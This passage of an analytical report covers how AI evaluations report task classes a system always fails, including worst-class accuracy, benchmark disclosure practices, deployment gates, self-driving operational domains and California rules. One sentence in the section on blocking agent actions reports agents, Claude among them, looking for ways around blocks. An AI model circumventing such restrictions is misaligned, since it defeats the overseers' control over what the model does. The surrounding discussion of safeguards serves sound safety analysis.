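| Average without the zero-success tasks | 51.6% (454 of 880 trials), for comparison only |
| Official hidden test | 32.05%, using a smaller vision-language model |
| Tasks with ten successes in ten trials | 11 |
| Tasks with one to nine successes | 77 |
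| Tasks with no success | 12, named below; each true rate could be as high as 26% |
| Worst tasks | Making pizza and cleaning a patio, with no success and no partial credit |
| Task weights | Equal, at 1% each, regardless of how often a household needs the task |
| Damage | Not scored; in failed trials the robot tipped over a cart and a cabinet and scattered food |
| Choice of trials | The developers selected the records from batches of evaluations |
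| Not tested | These tasks in real homes, homes unlike the seven simulated scenes, and requests that a robot should refuse |

| Task with no success in ten trials | Partial credit (0 to 1) | Possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling gift baskets | 0.65 | Low |
| Boxing books for storage | 0.55 | Low |
| Sorting vegetables | 0.51 | Low |
| Cleaning up a desk | 0.46 | Low |
| Sorting household items | 0.46 | Low |
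| Setting the fire | 0.34 | High |
| Packing a meal for delivery | 0.32 | Low |
| Cooking Brussels sprouts | 0.11 | Medium |
| Organizing items for work | 0.11 | Low |
| Canning food | 0.07 | High |
| Cleaning a patio | 0.00 | Low |
| Making pizza | 0.00 | Medium |

The severity ratings are only illustrations, because the developers did not publish any. Severity depends on how the robot fails. Failing to light a fire or finish canning is a nuisance, but dropping something burning on the carpet could burn the house down, and badly canned food can poison somebody. A "high" rating is therefore mainly a reason to watch the recordings of that task's trials first.

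The twelve zeros probably reflect the system's limits rather than impossible tasks, since people controlling the robot remotely recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The developers trained the system on these demonstrations.

The interval around 45.4% accounts only for chance variation between trials, not for how the developers selected the records. The hidden-test result lies far outside the interval.

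Leaving out the twelve tasks raises the average by 6.2 points without any change to the robot. A developer could reasonably leave out tasks the system doesn't support yet if the report named them and customers could not request them. But the resulting averages are a very poor way to compare systems, because each developer can leave out the tasks its system is worst at.

| Configuration | All 100 tasks | Without its own zero-success tasks |
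|---|---|---|
| One action model | 27.2% | 38.9% (70 tasks) |
| A model chosen for each task | 40.6% | 50.8% (80 tasks) |
| Complete system with corrections | 45.4% | 51.6% (88 tasks) |

Across all tasks, the corrections improve the average success rate by 4.8 points. When tasks with no successes are excluded, the improvement appears to be only 0.8 points, because the corrections led to occasional successes on some difficult tasks, which were then included in the average. Excluding tasks this way can even raise a system's average when it performs worse. The complete system made cabinet doors once in ten trials. If it had failed that trial too, the task would have been excluded and the average would have risen from 51.6% to 52.1%.

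### Worst-class accuracy

Some researchers use worst-class accuracy as a headline number, either instead of the average or next to it. It is the lowest success rate in any class:

$$s_{\text{worst}} = \min_k s_k .$$

A developer can't raise worst-class accuracy by improving tasks that already go well. System A never succeeds on its rare class, so its worst-class accuracy is 0%, compared with 96% for System B. Nobody who saw these scores would have ranked A first.

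Worst-class accuracy depends heavily on how the tester divides the test cases into classes. In Buolamwini and Gebru's data, the worst-class accuracy of Face++ is 83.5% when classes are based on skin type, 78.7% when based on sex and 65.5% when based on both. Finer classes would lower it further. If every test case were its own class, any system that made a single mistake would score zero.

Small categories also make the number noisy. ClawBench, a test of agents on live websites, has eight categories, the largest with 52 everyday tasks and the smallest with six finance tasks. The table shows how each of its five best models scores in its worst category. The counts follow from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues published.

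| Model | All tasks | Worst category | Successes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | Software development, 11.1% | 2 of 18 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | Pets, 18.2% | 2 of 11 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | Travel, 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | Pets, 0% | 0 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | Travel, 7.7% | 1 of 13 |

Qwen 3.5 overtakes Sonnet 4.6 by this measure, although each succeeded twice in its worst category. Haiku 4.5 moves from fifth to third because of one travel task.

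The category with the lowest score is also likely to be one where the model was unlucky. If a model had a one-in-three chance of success on every ClawBench task, about the same as Sonnet 4.6's average, it would have no weak category, but its lowest category score would still be 11.1% or less about 27% of the time. Sonnet 4.6's low score on software development is therefore weak evidence of a real problem there.

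Worst-class accuracy also stays at 0% as long as a system has no successes in at least one class, even if it improves on others. All three A²-MEAS configurations score 0%, although the number of tasks they never completed falls from 30 to 20 to 12. That count is more informative here, and the names of the tasks are more informative still. Worst-class accuracy works best when the tester chooses a few large classes in advance, as with the four groups in *Gender Shades*.

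When difficulty increases gradually, a tester may not need to group tasks into classes. *Not a Number* (Burnell et al., 2022) plots an agent's success against task features that steadily raise or lower its chances. It uses results from the Animal-AI competition, where agents with the same average could perform very differently on individual tests.

### What benchmarks and official guidance do now

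Researchers still publish much less than Burnell and colleagues asked for. The 2023 article cites an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. It partly blames leaderboards, which reward a high overall score, and strict page limits. Many researchers also fear that others will use detailed results to find flaws in their systems.

Developers' announcements can also leave out which tasks a system failed. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell discusses a report that placed a model in the 90th percentile on the bar exam but did not identify the questions the model had failed. A law firm would want to know whether those questions were important or came up often.

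Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) that leaderboards and technical reports still focus on overall comparisons, and that results for individual questions are reported inconsistently. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect these results.

Results for individual questions can also expose faults in a test. On one question in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, models that did better on the rest of the test tended to do worse (the correlation was −0.45). A wrong answer key would produce that pattern. A reader who saw only that the strongest models failed the question might mistake a fault in the test for a weakness the models share.

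Benchmarks from 2026 follow the recommendations to different degrees. The A²-MEAS results include the number of successes for every task, and Princeton University lists the frequency and severity of agents' rule violations in separate columns. ClawBench's main results include the zeros in each category but no intervals, so a 0% in finance, based on six tasks, looks as reliable as a 0% based on fifty.

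Official guidance has made more progress on statistics than on what to put in a report. NIST's statistical report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in scores. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones. Testers can use the difficulty estimates to find questions that almost every model fails, but someone still has to work out what those questions have in common.

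NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed the agency to research on agent reliability.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out agent evaluations and refers readers to other work, including that of Rabanser and colleagues. Evaluators can therefore get official help calculating an interval, but they still have to decide largely alone which failures to put on the first page of a report.

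### Objections to detailed reports

Many readers want one number because they have to compare a dozen systems and don't have time to read a hundred task results for each. Burnell and colleagues accept that averages are useful for this. The report can still put the average at the top if it also gives the number of tasks the system never completed, as in "45.4% overall, with no success on 12 of 100 tasks." Readers who care about a particular task can then look for it in the full table. This summary doesn't show how serious the failures are, so if one of the twelve is dangerous, the report should name it in the same sentence.

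A long table also makes it easy to quote results selectively. The developers of A²-MEAS could accurately advertise a perfect record on eleven household tasks, and a critic could just as accurately answer that the robot never made a pizza. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features before the test where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as a finding, but it does not stop anyone from quoting a true number out of context. Publishing the whole table at least lets readers check what a quotation left out. People can also quote selectively without a table, as the choice between 45.4% and 51.6% shows.

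A harder objection to answer is that developers choose the classes themselves, so they can hide a failure by merging it with tasks that go well. A²-MEAS never made a pizza, but if its developers had combined pizza with hot dogs, popcorn and bacon, they could have reported a 55% success rate for cooking. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as trustworthy as the people who write it, and doubt that a standard format could soon prevent misleading cards.

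Publishing the result of each test case is a better safeguard, because outsiders can then split the merged class again. But they also need to know what each case contained, and a fully public test may end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores. A developer could instead give the full results to an independent evaluator. As Barocas and colleagues point out, outside evaluators may have more credibility, but they often have fewer resources and can observe only what a system does, not how it works.

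Publishing a weakness can also help attackers, depending on whether they can trigger the failure and gain something from it. An attacker could do little with the fact that a robot can't assemble gift baskets, but could copy prompts from a published list of those that get past a language model's safeguards. The developer of that model can publish the type of failure and its rate, and withhold the prompts at least until there is a fix.

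Secrecy also has drawbacks. Buolamwini and Gebru tried to prevent misuse of their photographs by sharing them only for non-commercial research, so companies had to build their own collections to check their products. But Barocas and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that the published error rates led all three companies to address the gaps.

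## What deployment rules follow from a class that fails?

Once a report names a class of tasks that a system always fails, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the system. A deployment gate is a condition the system must meet before it is deployed. The simplest gate is a minimum average success rate. A developer or regulator could also set a minimum for every class, cap the expected harm, or restrict the system to the classes it passed.

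### Four gates for Systems A and B

System A succeeds on 97% of ordinary cases but fails on all of the rare cases, which make up 1% of the total. A failure does one unit of harm in an ordinary case and 1,000 in a rare one. System B succeeds on 96% of both kinds of case. The table applies each gate to both systems, using illustrative thresholds.

| Gate | System A | System B | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
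| Average success of at least 95% | Admitted | Admitted | No lost successes, but A does 10.03 units of harm per case |
| At least 90% success in every class | Rejected | Admitted | A's 9,603 successes in 10,000 cases |
| Expected harm of at most 1 unit per case | Rejected | Admitted | A's 9,603 successes in 10,000 cases |
| Use only in classes with at least 90% success | Admitted for ordinary cases | Admitted for all cases | No lost successes, if A recognizes every rare case |

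How much people lose by rejecting A depends on what they would use instead. They lose only three successes in 10,000 cases if they can switch to B, but all 9,603 of A's successes if A is the only system available.

Raising the minimum average doesn't help. At 97%, the gate would reject both A and B but admit the improved version of A, which averages 98.0% and does almost 23 times as much harm as B.

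Requiring a minimum success rate in every class would reject A, but it ignores severity, so it would also reject a household robot because it can't make pizza. The rule also requires a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 90% takes at least 29 successes in a row, and B would do that only 31% of the time. A test of 200 trials that allows up to 12 failures would pass B about 94% of the time, but every class would need its own 200 trials.

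A ceiling on expected harm accounts for severity, but it can allow a system that always fails in a dangerous class if that class is rare enough. If rare cases made up 0.05% of the total instead of 1%, A would do 0.53 units of harm per case and pass. Someone who cares only about total harm should accept that result. The bigger problem is that the result depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. If a rare failure were 10 times as bad as an ordinary one instead of 1,000 times, A would do 0.13 units of harm per case and pass easily.

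Limiting A to ordinary cases looks best because A never succeeded on a rare case anyway. It would do only 0.03 units of harm per case, far less than B. But this assumes that A recognizes every rare case and stops without doing harm. If it recognizes a share $r$ of them and fails on the rest, its expected harm is

$$H = 0.03 + 10(1-r).$$

A then does less harm than B only if it recognizes rare cases as reliably as B handles them, about 96% of the time. A would also lose about 480 successes in 10,000 if it stopped by mistake in 5% of ordinary cases.

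### Excluding a class from use

Developers of self-driving cars already exclude classes of situations by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists weather, time of day and type of road among these conditions. In ISO 21448, "designed" here means "specified" (ISO, 2022). The domain is therefore the developer's claim about what the car can handle, and someone still has to test that claim.

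Some limits are easy to enforce. Software can use a map to keep a car off freeways and a clock to keep it off the road at night. But to avoid a stopped school bus, the car has to recognize one, which may be what it can't do. The company then needs a substitute, such as not driving during school hours. The hours that Austin's schools asked Waymo to avoid cover about a third of the day. If a third of A's ordinary cases fell in those hours, the restriction would give up about 3,200 successes in 10,000 cases to prevent at most 100 rare failures. That could still be worthwhile if a rare failure can kill a child.

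UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to argue that an exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that isn't meant to drive in snow. Snow may still start falling during a trip, so the developer has to show that the car can stop in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable. A developer that excludes unpaved roads has to deal with a paved road that loses its markings during repairs.

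Other people can also send a vehicle outside its domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) points out that police or road officials may order a self-driving truck onto a detour that its developer did not include in that domain. The truck may then have to stop.

Separate limits for each situation can also allow more use than a single limit for all. *When and How Severely* (2026) studied how much sensor noise an AI driving model could tolerate in six kinds of driving scenario, and found that a single limit was stricter than necessary for four of them. The paper proposes a separate noise limit for each scenario, plus a cap on how often large errors occur in the car's planned path. The cap is needed because two kinds of interference can produce the same average error while one causes many more large errors. Since it applies to errors in the planned path, the cap does not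 directly limit injuries.

### When the car meets an excluded situation anyway

The usual fallback is to stop. Regulators use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. But three cases described by the California State Assembly show that stopping can go wrong in several ways.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign. A diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location had raised a false alarm. The alarm shut down the driving system without bringing the car to a safe stop, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

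In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and was right to stop, but it should have stayed stopped instead of driving on and dragging the pedestrian 20 feet.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get stationary cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. So stopping can itself cause harm. If each of A's stops caused 50 units of harm, excluding the rare class would leave A causing about 0.53 units of harm per case, slightly more than B.

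A car with someone in the driver's seat can hand over control instead, but that person may not be ready, and a robotaxi may have nobody to take over. UL 4600 covers whether the car gives the warning it is supposed to, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for a person to take over safely, so meeting the standard doesn't prove that a handover will work.

Remote assistance lets one person help several cars, but it works only if the car asks for help, the connection works, and the assistant is available and gives the right answer. In Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked for help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance when it can affect safety. UL 4600 covers how a vehicle responds to commands, but not whether a remote human operator makes the vehicle safe.

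California's DMV now requires companies to train and certify assistants for each type of request they answer, and assistants must be able to stop the car. Companies must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, but the rules for assistants don't set a minimum number or a maximum error rate. A company could therefore follow all of these rules and still have too few assistants during a power cut.

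### Known and unknown dangers in the standards

An older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part works as designed. Its examples include a sensor with too short a range and a system that can't handle an unusual road sign because its specification left that sign out. A car that has never learned to recognize a stopped school bus would also fall under ISO 21448.

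The standard sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the system, restrict its use or arrange for a person to take over. They then test the known situations, estimate the risk from unknown ones, argue that the total risk is acceptable, and monitor the system once it is in use (summarized in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

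Simulation can help engineers find unknown dangers. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates simulator layouts with features such as clutter or a narrow passage. When a layout makes the navigation system break a safety limit, engineers add that layout to the known dangers and work on a fix. The method can find combinations of features that nobody had tried, but it can't reveal dangers that the simulator doesn't model.

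For unknown situations, the recommended methods include exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the required test distance becomes infeasible for highly automated cars if developers calculate it as they do for driver assistance. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in every method they reviewed for reducing that distance, and none could fully replace road testing.

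An example in ISO 21448 shows how developers can set a limit. An automatic braking system might brake for no reason and cause the car behind to hit it. The example requires this to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive $M$ miles a year and have $N$ rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

$$D = M/N .$$

Under the example's statistical model, a test would need about $3D$ miles without unnecessary braking to show this with 95% confidence. The limit is cautious in one respect, because not every unnecessary stop causes a crash. But it is an average over all roads, so the system could meet it while braking every time it passes under one bridge.

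Whether System A passes under ISO 21448 depends on which principle the developer chooses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several that the standard allows. One is a positive risk balance, where the safety benefits must outweigh any new risks. If human drivers caused 12 units of harm per case, A could pass with 10.03. Another is to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. A would then have to avoid the rare class if it could do so easily, even if it was already safer than people overall. The second principle is better for a class that always fails, because developers should prevent a failure that is easy to prevent even when the average is good.

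UL 4600 instead requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The standard gives developers long lists of things to consider, which it describes as incomplete. The car doesn't have to handle everything on them, but the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify how much risk society should accept or how to compare the severity of different accidents, so it does not provide the factor of 1,000.

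### California's rules of April 2026

California now requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can offer a commercial driverless service. At each stage, the DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. To change an existing permit, for example to add a new area, a company must test for another 25,000 miles.

Some dangerous situations are so rare that they may never come up in a test over these distances. The table gives the chance that a situation never comes up during a test, assuming that encounters happen at random.

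| Average distance between encounters | Missed in 25,000 miles | Missed in 50,000 miles | Missed in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 8% | 0.7% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50,000 miles | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 250,000 miles | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 1 million miles | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A car has to drive about 150,000 miles to have a 95% chance of meeting a once-in-50,000-miles situation at least once. Meeting it once isn't much of a test. If a car meets five stopped school buses in 50,000 miles and handles all five correctly, its true failure rate with stopped school buses could still be as high as 45%.

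Encounters also depend on when and where a company tests. The California DMV requires the test miles to come from "throughout the intended operational design domain," so a company that plans to drive during school hours can't do all its testing at midnight. But the DMV counts miles, not encounters. Waymo's fleet drove 50,000 miles about every four hours in autumn 2025, so that total is very easy for a large company to reach.

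Besides meeting the mileage requirement, companies must submit a safety case with 14 elements. The element on testing says that a company's description "may include" how its tests cover known and unknown dangerous situations. The DMV is right to ask about this, but "may" leaves companies room to answer vaguely. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case, and it approves a commercial permit only if testing satisfies it that the car poses no "unreasonable risk." The rules do not define that term, as Inside Global Tech points out. ISO 21448 defines it as risk that is unacceptable by society's moral standards, which doesn't give regulators a numerical threshold either.

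The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the declared domain. Companies must also list the conditions in which a car can't operate reliably and explain what the car does when it encounters them.

A company must file a new application for seven kinds of change to its commercial service, including new areas, new types of road, longer hours and a large increase in speed. A software update isn't one of them, so a release like Waymo's in August 2025, which made its cars drive past school buses, would not by itself require new test miles.

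Emergency zones avoid one of the main problems with excluding a situation, because the car doesn't have to recognize a fire or a flood. An emergency official marks an area, and the company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. These rules could have helped during the San Francisco power cut. But a zone exists only after an official sends a message, so the first cars may reach an emergency before then. The two-minute limit also covers only the company's instruction, so some cars may still be in the zone after two minutes.

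The DMV can now restrict a permit instead of suspending or revoking it. It can reduce the fleet, limit where, when or in what weather the cars drive, or require a person in the car. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in 2023, the DMV lacked this power and had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. A smaller fleet has fewer failures in total, but each car is as likely to fail as before. For a failure around school buses, limiting hours or requiring safety drivers would be much better targeted.

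### Lifting a restriction after a fix

A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must agree once it is satisfied, but the rules don't specify how much evidence that takes.

Testers should first retest the class that failed, using cases that the engineers didn't see while working on the fix, because the fix may work only on the cases they saw. If the system used to fail every time, a few successes show that something has changed, but it takes 299 in a row to show that it now fails less than 1% of the time. Testers should also repeat the tests that the system used to pass, because an update can introduce a new defect.

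The company should then monitor the class separately after release, counting both encounters and failures. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, or 200 a week. The company and the regulator could agree in advance to bring the restriction back if the system fails eight times in the first 300 encounters. A system that fails in 1% of encounters would have about a 1% chance of triggering this rule, while one that fails in 5% would have about a 98% chance. The 300 encounters would take a week and a half.

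Eight failures near schoolchildren may be too many. The rule could restore the restriction after a single failure, but a system that fails 1% of the time would then have a 95% chance of bringing it back. Keeping safety drivers in the cars during this period would be better, although early takeovers could hide whether the fix works, as they did in the disengagement reports.

Waymo reported its fix complete in November 2025, but its cars kept passing school buses. Koopman asks how outsiders can trust such announcements and suggests something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence. After enough dangerous violations, a company would have to stop operating, either altogether or in the situation where the violations occur. California police can now issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which is part of what such a system needs. But the California State Assembly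 paper says the notices carry no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with them.

### Blocking actions and requiring approval

Developers can restrict language-model agents in similar ways, by blocking some types of action or requiring a person to approve them. Blocking is easier for an agent than for a car when the dangerous class is a type of action. If an agent can delete records only through one tool, the developer can remove that tool, and the agent doesn't have to recognize dangerous cases. ClawBench similarly blocked agents' final requests on live websites.

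Blocking an action only in certain situations is much harder than blocking it entirely. A refund may be right for one customer and wrong for the next, and software that can't tell the two apart can't apply the block correctly, just as a car that can't recognize a school bus can't follow a rule about school buses. An agent may also look for a way around the block, as Claude did in most of the incidents that Anthropic reported. The block therefore has to cover every tool that can produce the same result, including general ones such as a web browser.

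Requiring human approval keeps the benefit of actions that are usually right, but it works only if the reviewer notices the wrong ones. If a person reviewed all of System A's rare cases and caught 99% of its failures, expected harm would fall from 10.03 to 0.13 units. If the reviewer caught only half, expected harm would be about 5.03 units, more than 11 times System B's.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm human approval prevents. Experiments on people supervising machines suggest that reviewers will miss more errors if they review hundreds of correct actions for each wrong one. It therefore seems better to require approval for a few dangerous types of action than for everything an agent does.

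### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against strict gates is that delay can also kill people. In a 2017 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their U.S. scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
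| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. They improve faster because they drive more miles, and they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

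The result depends on the assumption that cars keep improving through use. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect." RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, the self-driving company, and said this had not influenced the study.

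Excluding a class of situations can answer much of this objection, because the cars can drive everywhere else without waiting for a fix. In the two scenarios, early release saves 520,000 more lives than late release. If the benefit is proportional to the miles driven, permanently excluding 1% of driving would reduce the 1.1 million lives saved by early release by about 11,000. Excluding a third would reduce them by about 370,000, which is still less than the loss from waiting. On these assumptions, waiting would be equally good only if the exclusion removed nearly half the benefit.

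The benefit may not be proportional to miles, however. If a company excludes late nights, when many human drivers are drunk or tired, it could give up a much larger share of the safety benefit than of the miles. An exclusion can also slow the improvement that Kalra and Groves count on, because cars that avoid a situation collect no experience of it. Using safety drivers in those situations would solve that problem, but a small company may not be able to afford them.

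Restricting a class doesn't help if nobody knows the class exists, if neither the car nor a proxy such as time or place can identify it, or if stopping is as dangerous as carrying on. The choice then is whether to release the whole system or hold it back. If its total harm is clearly lower than that of the human drivers it would replace, Kalra and Groves's argument favours release, even with a class that always fails. But there may be no good estimate of that total before release, because a few hundred thousand test miles provide very little evidence about deaths or rare dangers. A small fleet with safety drivers can begin to gather that evidence without making everyone wait for a perfect car.
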